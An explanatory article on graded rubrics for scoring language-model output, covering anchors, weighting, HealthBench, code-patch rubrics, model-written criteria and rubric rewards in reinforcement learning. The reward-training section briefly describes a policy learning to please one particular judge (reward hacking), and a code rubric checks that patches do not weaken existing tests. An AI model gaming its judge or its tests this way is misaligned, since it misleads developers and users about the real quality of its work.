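# Graded Rubrics for Judging Open-Ended Model Output: Criteria, Score Anchors and Weighting Toward Known Weaknesses

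## What a graded rubric is and what it is used for

A graded rubric is a scoring guide that lists the criteria for judging a piece of work, describes weak and strong work on each, and gives a rule for combining the scores into a total. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Since about 2023, AI researchers have also used language models to judge the output of other language models, and they increasingly give those judges a rubric.

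Graded rubrics are needed for work that has no answer key. A program can compare a sum with the correct answer or run code against tests, but it can't check in the same way whether an essay persuades, whether medical advice covers what the patient needed to hear, or whether a web page looks as though somebody designed it. Much code also needs a rubric, since it can pass every test and still be very hard to maintain. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adds long research reports and tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, where how the model reaches the result matters as well as the result itself.

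A simple way to grade open-ended output is to ask for a single number. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a typical prompt, with instructions for a language model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and then give each reply an overall score from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't specify what a 7 means, or how much lost accuracy good detail can make up for. The judge has to decide both, and may decide differently for the next reply. Human raters have the same trouble. *Development of a Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale for Leadership* (Toumbeva, Ratwani and colleagues, 2018) describes a US Army school for officer candidates where instructors rated 29 leadership qualities using a form that defined each only briefly. Two instructors might rate the same behaviour differently, one as satisfactory and the other as needing improvement.

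### The parts of a rubric

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a toddler's fever, and somebody has to grade the reply. The model that wrote the reply is the *generator*. The person or model that grades it is the *judge*. An invented rubric for the job might look like this, with each row scored from 0 to 4:

| Dimension | Weight | Earns a 4 | Earns a 2 | Earns a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
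| Accuracy | 3 | Every medical statement is correct | There is an error, but it would not change what the parent does | An error could harm the child |
| Completeness | 2 | The reply meets all four criteria | The reply meets two | The reply meets none |
| Clarity | 1 | A tired parent could act on it after one reading | The advice is there, but the parent has to hunt for it | The parent could not tell what to do |

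Each row is a *dimension*, an aspect of quality with a graded scale. The descriptions under the scores are *score anchors*, which define what each score means. The judge scores completeness using four *criteria*, statements to mark as met or not met, such as "names the warning signs that call for a doctor" or "takes the child's age into account". The *weight* sets how much a dimension counts toward the total.

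The usual total is a weighted average. With weights $w_i$ and scores $s_i$,

$$\text{total} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If accuracy has a weight of 3, completeness 2 and clarity 1, a reply that earns 4, 2 and 3 on those criteria gets (3×4 + 2×2 + 1×3) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 19/6, or about 3.17 out of 4. A second reply that is less accurate but fuller and clearer earns 2, 4 and 4, for a total of 18/6 = 3.00. With equal weights, the second reply would have scored higher, by 3.33 to 3.00. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total on the original scale, so scores remain comparable across prompts with different numbers of criteria. Scores can also be combined in other ways, such as letting a failure on one criterion fail the whole reply.

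AI researchers use the word "rubric" loosely. In education, a rubric must describe levels of performance, and a list of yes-or-no items is called a checklist. Many machine learning "rubrics" are weighted checklists. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, allows a single rubric to combine yes-or-no items, items with performance levels, and items that sort an output into unordered categories.

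A rubric also differs from a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to give each output a single score. The reward model's standard of quality is stored in its parameters, so people can't read it, dispute it or change a line of it as they can with a rubric.

### One score or several, one output or two

A *holistic* judgement gives the whole output a single score. An *analytic* one scores each criterion separately and combines the results. Rao and Callison-Burch use the analytic form by default and ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call. They mainly worry that a judge who scores everything at once will let one quality affect the score for another, so that a fluent reply gets credit for accuracy it lacks. Separate scores also let researchers see which criteria the judges disagree about, and let whoever revises the work see what to fix. This approach requires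 many more calls to the judge.

In an intermediate form, the judge reads the full list of criteria and then gives one overall score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with this single score and with fixed weights for each criterion, and the single score gave the best results overall. They found fixed weights hard to tune and sometimes brittle. However, a single score doesn't show how much each criterion contributed.

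A judge can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. Gu and colleagues report that language models agree with people more closely on such comparisons than on numerical scores. But a comparison cannot show whether either output is good, and the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 120 for 16 answers to one prompt. Comparisons can also use a rubric. The method in *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare outputs under criteria that adapt to the case, then combines the resulting preferences outside the judge.

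### Where the method came from

Score anchors come from personnel psychology. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed what are now called behaviourally anchored rating scales, which use examples of observable behaviour to mark points on the scale. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) built on their proposal, using factor analysis to split ratings of engineers into separate components.

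In focus groups, instructors at the officer school said that a candidate who needs improvement in confidence may waver or ask others to decide, while an outstanding one makes a sound decision in good time and can explain the reasoning. Toumbeva and colleagues turned answers like these into anchors for a four-level scale. The instructors liked the scale, mostly as a guide for newcomers, but asked for a plain go or no-go rating for qualities of character. The groups were very small, with two to five people each. Raters who use anchors can still be lenient or disagree with one another.

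The familiar rubric grid comes from schools and universities. Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics* describes the standard version, in which the teacher scores traits such as thesis, evidence and mechanics separately, adds up the scores, and may weight them by importance. From 2023, language models also served as graders, at first often with only a numeric scale, such as 1 to 10. By 2025, researchers were using rubric scores to train models.

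### Measuring and comparing models

The most direct use is to find out which system does better. ResearcherBench, a benchmark for AI systems that search the literature and write reports, has 65 expert questions on AI research and 931 yes-or-no criteria, about 14 to a question. Weights run from 1 for a nice extra to 3 for a core finding. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three systems on it with two different judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash:

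| System | Score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but OpenAI's score rose 15 points when the judge changed and the rubric stayed the same. The gap between the top two systems was statistically significant under Claude but not under Gemini. In the benchmark's original results, which used an older Claude judge, OpenAI was narrowly ahead. A rubric score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and small gaps between systems are doubtful even when the criteria are detailed.

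### Feedback for revision

The second use of a rubric is to guide work in progress. Anthropic published an account by Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, of trying to get Claude, the company's model, to build better web pages. The question "Is this design beautiful?" had proved hard to answer consistently, so Rajasekaran wrote four criteria instead (design quality, originality, craft and functionality). He gave them to two copies of the model, one to generate pages and one to judge them. The judge opened each page in a browser, clicked around, scored it on every criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the page or started again in a new style. Each run went through 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours.

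The scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Rajasekaran thought the later pages were better overall, but regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The first page, built before the judge had scored anything, was already better than what Claude produced without the criteria, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the rubric's wording serving as an instruction. All of this rests on one developer's judgment, without a blind comparison.

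In such a loop, the generator uses the critique to revise its output, but the model itself does not change from one job to the next. The separate scores and comments are more useful for revision than the total score.

### Reward in training

Reinforcement learning changes the model, called the *policy* in this setting. The policy produces an answer and receives a number as its reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. In mathematics, the reward can come from checking the final answer, but a rubric supplies the reward where no such check exists.

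Most of this work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Other terms in the formula keep each update small and stop the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

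Say four replies about the toddler's fever earn 3.5, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.5. The average is 3.0 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four much worse replies, with 1.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, would give exactly the same advantages. So would 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The general level of the group drops out of the calculation, and the division by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps as well. (Some accounts, such as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), give a simpler form that only subtracts the average, and there the size of the gaps still counts.)

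Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which is simpler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage is then measured entirely against the other answers in its group, so people often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than older methods. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

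If all the answers in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The first design rule in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) is therefore that rewards must differ whenever the answers differ in quality. A pass-or-fail reward breaks this rule on hard prompts, where every answer fails. A rubric gives partial credit, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that this matters most early in training, when it can still rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers. Rubric scores can still tie, so the rubric training runs in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which used eight answers per prompt, resampled any group whose scores were all equal. The pass-or-fail runs used for comparison did not, because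 resampling would have hidden the stall they were meant to demonstrate. That choice is reasonable, but it means the difference between the two sets of runs reflects the resampling as well as the rubric.

In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics made a much better training reward than a plain rating. The experiment used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They built training rewards from 3,500 of its prompts and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others. When the judge gave a plain rating from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. When the judge also saw a reference answer, the score rose to 31.7%. Rubrics written by a language model led to 32.0% if it had not seen the reference answer and 35.9% if it had, while the physicians' rubrics led to 34.8%. The paper calls even the weakest rubric significantly better than grading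 against the reference answer, but a gap of 0.3 points hardly supports that.

Some of that advantage may have other causes. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and the smaller GPT-4o-mini applied them, so the larger model's medical knowledge could have reached the judge through the criteria. GPT-4o-mini also graded answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, and a policy can learn to write answers that one particular judge scores highly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the rubric reward as a proxy because the score can rise when quality does not. The science results are harder to explain this way because they come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The rubric-trained model still beat the one trained on plain ratings there, by up to a relative 7%.

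## Breaking quality into dimensions and criteria

Most people can tell a good answer from a bad one before they can explain the difference. Writing a rubric mostly means finding that explanation, and it goes better when the writer has real outputs to look at.

### From a first impression to criteria

Suppose a town wants short summaries of its council meetings for residents who missed them. (The example is invented.) Whoever writes the rubric starts by collecting a dozen summaries from different people and models and sorting them into good and bad on instinct. The next job is to compare them in pairs and note what the worse one got wrong, however petty. Notes about the same sort of fault go together and become a dimension. Each note then becomes a criterion that a judge can check against the summary and the minutes:

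| Note on a bad summary | Dimension | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions parking but not what the council decided | Coverage | States the outcome of every vote |
| Has the library vote the wrong way round | Accuracy | Reports every vote as the minutes do |
| I still don't know when the fee goes up | Usefulness | Gives the date on which each change takes effect |
| Half of it is apologies for absence | Economy | Leaves out procedure that affected no decision |

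If nobody can find or imagine a summary that meets one criterion and fails another, the two criteria measure the same thing and the rubric counts it twice. Scoring the dozen summaries and comparing the results with the first instinctive sorting can reveal gaps in the rubric. A summary that meets every criterion but still seems bad, perhaps because it gives only one side of a bitter argument, points to a missing criterion.

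Decent evidence supports starting from sample outputs when writing criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each pair from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with criteria it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% with criteria it had written after reading eight sample answers.

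People also change their minds about what matters once they begin grading. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) cites earlier work that calls this "criteria drift". A first rubric is therefore a draft, and the first batch of scores is a reason to revise it. A rubric for general use can start from the literature instead. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes a rubric for AI in health care whose first version came from 69 publications and then went through an expert panel, a pilot and a round of assessor feedback.

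A judge can check a criterion only if it can see the relevant evidence. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) sorts 2,464 criteria by the ability needed to check them. Some require the judge to recompute a figure from its inputs. Others require it to open a file, because converting the file to plain text erases the structure being checked. A judge may also miss a fault even when it has the evidence. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the judge caught 70% of the chatbot replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Their framework lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which is better than guessing.

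### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench has the best-known rubrics of this kind. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions, which HealthBench calls axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

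Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring. A criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or mistaken behaviour. If $p_i$ is the value of criterion $i$, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i},$$

and anything below 0 counts as 0. In one of their examples, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure is still falling after treatment. Telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two earns 10 points, and failing to direct them to emergency help costs 10. Mentioning fluid resuscitation earns 7, and giving specific doses of clotting factor earns 8. The reply under test mentioned fluids but not calling for help, and gave no dose, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes 0. Had it opened by telling the user to call for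 help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The reward and the penalty concern nearly the same behaviour, so the one omission counts twice. That fails the overlap test, though here it may be deliberate, since the omission could kill the patient.

HealthBench mixes criteria written for a single conversation with 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, gives a breakdown of 41,180 criteria, a large part of the benchmark. Of these, 85% applied to only one conversation. About 70% of the total described content the answer should contain, and the rest described content to avoid.

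Physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. They then reanalysed 60,896 physician judgements. Most cases had two graders, and the graders split on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of the items as met, and two graders marking items at random at that rate would split about 35% of the time, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

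The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation had a clearer effect, multiplying the odds of a split by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller test conversations may therefore reduce disagreement more than sharpening the wording of the criteria. However, these figures cover only the 34 consensus criteria, not the conversation-specific ones that make up most of the benchmark, where vague wording could have a larger effect.

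### Choosing the form of the criteria

Generic dimensions, such as Anthropic's four for web pages, make scores comparable across tasks and only have to be written once. But they don't cover requirements specific to one case, such as a particular drug that a patient needs. Zheng and colleagues combined generic and specific criteria in a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes/no criteria each. Complex cases got a larger share of specific criteria than simple ones, and about 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. In a pilot, short lists missed central content, long ones spread the score over minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. The specific criteria were expensive. A physician took 8 to 16 hours to write a case, review took another 2 to 4, and the whole benchmark cost roughly 1.6 million yuan to build.

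The next choice is between a graded dimension and a yes/no checklist. The usual argument for checklists, given in *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, is that each verdict concerns one narrow point, so a weaker judge can deliver it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested both forms on 100 chatbot conversations, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion. It matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria, though it came within one level in 85% to 93% of cases.

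That comparison favors the checklist, because a scale with more levels leaves more ways to disagree. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was slightly higher for the graded criterion of naturalness (0.72, with partial credit for near misses) than for the yes/no criterion of factual accuracy (0.64). This evidence is limited, because the set had only one yes/no criterion and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch sensibly recommend yes/no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and graded levels where quality varies by degree.

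Checklists also require judgement. RiceChem is a set of university chemistry answers that teaching assistants marked against 27 yes/no criteria. The same judge agreed with the human marks 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. A smaller model trained specifically on the task had reached 86.8%. A criterion such as "Engages critically with the evidence" still takes judgement even when the answer must be yes or no. When Claude and Gemini judged the research reports in ResearcherBench, they disagreed on 14% to 15% of verdicts about enumeration and depth, but on 27.9% of those about critical analysis.

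Shen and colleagues say that a reward can replace any penalty. This is true for choosing between two answers to the same prompt, because docking 10 points from an answer that recommends a dangerous dose leaves the same gap as giving 10 points to an answer that doesn't. But the normalised score changes. Under HealthBench's formula, the reward version adds 10 to the denominator and gives 10 points to every answer that avoids the fault, even a blank one. Penalties therefore suit serious faults that most answers avoid. Separately, training can upset the balance between penalties and rewards. Zheng and colleagues used neither penalties nor weights, and concede that their criteria don't capture how severe an error is.

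Each criterion should also contain only one requirement. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) uses a model to check that each candidate criterion has "exactly one independently fail-able requirement". The model also checks that the criterion is specific, answerable from the response, likely to mean the same to different judges, and able to separate better responses from worse.

A HealthBench criterion described by Ravichandran and colleagues shows the problem with combining two requirements. A user demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to give any details. The criterion awards 5 points if the response answers the query and recommends professional advice. The response declined to give a diagnosis and suggested seeing a professional. The evaluators awarded all 5 points, citing only the recommendation. Whether a refusal counts as answering the query is debatable, but the combined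 criterion let them award full points without settling that question.

However, splitting a criterion can give partial credit to an answer that is useless without the missing part. If "names the drug and its dose" becomes two criteria, for example, an answer with the right drug and no dose earns half the credit.

### Code: what tests can settle

Faulty code can pass its tests, even though code looks easier to grade because programs can run. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The program crashed when users placed a small inset chart inside a larger one and saved the figure with its margins trimmed, because it called a layout function without the drawing object that the function needed. A language model wrote a patch that returned a box of zero size whenever the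 object was missing. The patch stopped the crash and passed every test, but it also made the trimming step ignore the inset, so the inset was no longer placed correctly in the saved figure.

The questions about such a patch need different kinds of checking:

| Question | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Does saving the figure still crash? | The existing tests |
| Does the inset keep its place and size? | A new test could check this, but the existing ones did not |
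| Does the patch change only what the bug requires? | A reader with the list of changes |
| Does the fix sit where the project would expect it? | A reader who knows the codebase |
| Could the next developer follow it? | A reader |

Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project and write a rubric of yes/no criteria under four headings: the scope of the changes, agreement with the bug report, integrity (such as not weakening existing tests) and behaviour when the program runs. Their Matplotlib rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, which the patch did not do. Criteria for code easily become descriptions of one solution. For example, the same rubric required the patch to set one particular variable before calling the function, so a patch that also stopped the crash, but by fetching the missing object and passing it along, would have failed that criterion.

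To measure how common this was, they sampled 100 problems, took the patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and had GPT-5 classify the criticisms made under the rubric. It rated 54% as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were low in value, for reasons that included over-specified fixes and redundant criteria. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so it was reviewing its own criticisms, and the true share of useful ones may be lower. Patches by human developers averaged 0.82 on Claude's rubrics and tended to lose points on scope, where the criteria could be too exact about which lines to edit.

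Rubrics were nevertheless good at picking patches. Qwen3-32B, a small open model, wrote 16 patches for each of 500 real bug reports, and the rubric score determined which one to keep. The chosen patch passed the hidden tests 40.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for random choice and 33.6% for choosing with tests that Claude wrote for the purpose. A perfect chooser would have reached 51.4%. The experiment measured only whether patches passed tests, so it provides no evidence about the bottom rows of the table. Readability has the least support of all, because the scheme for classifying complaints counts purely stylistic ones as low-value and none of the four headings covers whether another person could maintain the code.

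### Criteria written by models

Experts are slow and expensive, so models now write many rubrics. Siro and colleagues tested how well this works with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four tasks and then applied them. They typically produced five to eight criteria per task, and most of these matched something in the human rubric for the same data. Showing the models a good and a bad output first had mixed effects. The overlap with human criteria rose from 73% to 94% for Llama and fell from 86% to 68% for GPT-4o. (A lower overlap isn't necessarily worse, since a new criterion may be a good one.)

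Reliability depended heavily on the task. When different models scored the same chat replies with Llama's criteria, their intraclass correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81. This statistic is near 1 when judges agree on which outputs are better and near 0 when they don't. On summaries of biomedical papers it never rose above 0.19, regardless of the source of the criteria. Siro and colleagues attribute the drop to the need for factual and specialist knowledge. That probably explains part of it, but agreement was as low on clarity (−0.02) as on accuracy (0.04), and judging clarity shouldn't require much knowledge of biology. The statistic also falls when the outputs are all of similar quality, which could explain some of the drop.

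Bad criteria can't fully explain why model judges disagree with human scores, because the judges still disagreed on some tasks when given human criteria. With those criteria, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.81 on chat replies but only 0.14 on biomedical summaries. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Shen and colleagues try to repair model-written rubrics with Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A model first proposes criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, RRD treats it as too coarse and has the model split it. For example, "covers the main decisions" might become "gives the new parking fee" and "says when it starts". One filter then removes criteria that largely repeat others, and a second removes any that favour the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those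 of GPT-4o. This repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

A bound on the judge's error rate explains why splitting and filtering belong together. Suppose there are $m$ equally weighted criteria. Each leans toward the better answer by an average amount $\mu$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise of any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. Then

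$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right).$$

Each additional criterion that favors the better response more often than not tightens the bound if the criteria are uncorrelated. If they have correlation $\rho$, $m$ criteria are equivalent to only $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At $\rho = 0.3$, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones and twenty to 3.0, and the limit is about 3.3 however many are added. Lengthening a rubric with overlapping criteria therefore adds very little, and giving the overlapping criteria less weight helps.

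The table gives the percentage of correct choices. PPE is a second benchmark, with about 10,000 pairs of answers that people had compared.

| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
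| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

In three of the four columns, criteria written after seeing samples still did slightly worse than no rubric, and only splitting and filtering the criteria raised the judge above that baseline. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that splitting can go too far and produce criteria about stylistic quirks of the eight samples. They also acknowledge that the weak-model filter assumes the stronger model gives the better answer. This may be false in domains where people prefer caution or brevity, so they suggest turning the filter off there.

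The model that writes the criteria also affects how consistently a judge applies them. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 apply 100 criteria from each of two models five times. GPT-5's verdict changed between runs on 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

### Whether the parts add up to the whole

The main objection to analytic judging is that quality may not divide into separate criteria. A summary can meet every criterion and still read like a filled-in form, and an essay that breaks several rules may be the best one submitted. An answer can also collect scattered points while leaving out a key safety check. To address this, Zheng and colleagues devised a score that gives no credit until an answer meets 10 of its 30 criteria. Under this score, the results for eleven leading models fell from between 39.6% and 52.1% to between 17.8% and 32.9%.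 Most of that fall comes from the formula itself, since a model that met exactly 15 criteria in every case would drop from 50% to 29%, regardless of which 15 they were.

The way they chose the threshold casts more doubt on checklists. Physicians from leading hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked them. The average answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. If practising doctors meet a third of the criteria and chatbots meet up to half, the rubric may be rewarding thoroughness more than medical judgement. The comparison is loose, since GPT-5.1, not physicians, marked the chatbots' answers, but it suggests testing any rubric on work that experts already respect.

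Direct comparisons of the two ways of judging have mixed results. Gunjal and colleagues got their best training results when the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall score. Shen and colleagues' judges did worse with criteria written blind than with no criteria. But RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by up to 17.7 points. Choosing patches with the rubrics for code also gave better results than having a judge give each patch a single score, by 3.5 points for one patch-writing model and 4.0 for another.

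In both of these successes, however, the rubric contained information that the holistic judge lacked. Half of RRD's sample answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many JudgeBench questions depend on correct facts or reasoning, so the criteria could include hints about the correct answer. When all the samples came from GPT-4o itself, RRD scored 57.4% with equal weights, barely above the 55.6% without a rubric, and 62.3% with the adjusted weights. The code rubrics drew on Claude's tour of the project. Without that tour, they did about as well as the single score for one model (36.6% against 37.1%) and a little better for the other (52.8% against 50.2%), with a margin of error of around two points. Much of the measured gain seems to come from what the rubric's author knew, and less from dividing up the judgement.

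Rao and Callison-Burch also tested whether separate scores for each rubric item could guide revision. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-line instruction for reviewing scientific papers, and its reviews scored 0.47 on a ten-item rubric. A second model then read which items the reviews had failed and rewrote the instruction. The score rose to 0.85, close to the 0.82 from an expert's instruction. This probably overstates the improvement, because the same rubric supplied both the feedback and the final score. With a different judge and fresh reviews, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, still below the expert instruction's 0.78.

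## Choosing a scale and writing score anchors

Some criteria need only a yes or no, but for a graded one, the rubric's author must choose a scale and say what each score means.

### What an anchor has to do

A label alone isn't enough to anchor a score. The judge in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) scored answers on a scale from 0 to 5, with the scores labeled unacceptable, poor, fair, good, very good and excellent. An answer needed a 4 to pass, so passing depended on the difference between "good" and "very good", which the labels don't explain.

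A useful anchor describes something the judge can find in the output, and neighbouring anchors should differ in a way the judge can point to. One way to check this is to ask what would have to change for a borderline output to move up a level. If the only answer is that it would have to be better, the anchors need rewriting.

The top anchor should describe work better than most of what the model produces now. If ordinary competent outputs already earn the top score, the scale can't show later improvement. It helps to base the top anchor on the best work available, including work by experts, and not only on model outputs.

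The dimension below, again for the invented summaries of council meetings, is usefulness to a resident who missed the meeting. It covers only the decisions that the summary reports, because a summary that omits a decision already loses marks under coverage.

| Score | Anchor | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Meets level 4, and also says what residents can still do (object, apply, appeal), where and by when, or that nothing is open to them | Extremely useful |
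| 4 | For every decision, says what changes and for whom, and gives any date, price or place people need in order to act | Very useful |
| 3 | For every decision, says what changes and for whom, but leaves out a date, price or place that people need | Fairly useful |
| 2 | Reports at least one decision, but for one or more of them the reader can't tell what changes or for whom | Slightly useful |
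| 1 | Reports what the council discussed but no decisions | Not useful |

Suppose a model writes this summary:

> The council voted to raise the price of a resident's parking permit from £40 to £55 a year for renewals after 1 March. It also approved new opening hours for the library, although several residents spoke against them. The chair thanked everyone for a constructive debate.

With the poor version, one judge could reasonably give it a 4 because the parking news is so exact, and another a 3 because the library news lacks detail. With the anchors, it gets a 2 because the reader learns that the library's hours will change but not how. Adding "From April it will close on Mondays" would raise the score to 4.

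A 2 may seem harsh for a summary that gets the parking fee exactly right. If the rubric's author agrees, the problem is the word "every" in levels 3 and 4, which the author can change to "most". The poor version has no specific word that the author could change to fix a harsh score.

Some evidence supports naming visible features. In two comparisons within a rubric, on the cohesion of essays and the verbosity of chatbot replies, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges came closest to human raters where a level description described something visible in the text. Judges fell short where the meaning of a level seemed to depend on knowledge only the raters had. For instance, raters of essays by English learners may compare each essay with those of other learners, while a model reads "frequent errors" literally. An anchor that relies on such a comparison should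 specify the comparison group.

Clearer wording can also make judges agree more with one another without bringing their scores closer to human scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports this result for five model judges, using rubrics that a model had clarified without seeing any human scores. If the rubric author interprets a dimension differently from users, a more precise anchor will make judges apply the author's interpretation more consistently. Testing draft anchors on outputs that people have already scored shows whether the interpretations differ.

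### Anchors built from examples

Smith and Kendall's behaviourally anchored rating scales come with a procedure for testing anchors before use. People who know the job first agree on the dimensions and write examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each. A second group who also know the job then receive the examples, shuffled and without labels. They assign each one to the dimension they think it illustrates and place it at a level on the scale.

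This step is called *retranslation*, after the practice of checking a translation by translating it back into the original language. An example is discarded if the sorters disagree about which dimension it belongs to or place it at widely different levels. Each remaining example's position on the scale is the average of the sorters' placements. Finley (1975) used this procedure on the anchors for a comparison of rating methods.

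Suppose ten residents sort examples for the council rubric by criterion and level. Nine put "gives the new price but not the date it starts" under usefulness at level 3, so that example stays in the rubric. The residents split "opens with the most controversial vote" between usefulness, coverage and economy, so that one is dropped, even if its author thought it was sensible. A quicker version of this check is to shuffle the five anchors and ask a language model to put them back in order. If it can't, a judge probably can't tell the levels apart either.

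The procedure is laborious, and it has helped less than its supporters hoped. Personnel researchers have published a great deal on rating scale design, and reviewers have tended to find the results disappointing. Atkin and Conlon (1978), in *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, concluded that the method still had unsolved theoretical problems and that research should turn to how raters process information. An anchor can help only with the last step of that process, choosing a score, after the rater has already missed or forgotten some details.

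Very specific examples can also mislead raters. *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* describes an experiment in which 180 people rated videotaped lectures using anchors that described good or bad moments from the lecture that were not typical of it. The concern was that raters who recognised such a moment would score the whole lecture by it. A model judge could make the same mistake if an anchor includes "for example, gives the parking fee" and the summary happens to give it. It is safer for the anchor to state the general rule and make clear that any example is only an example.

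### Which levels need a description

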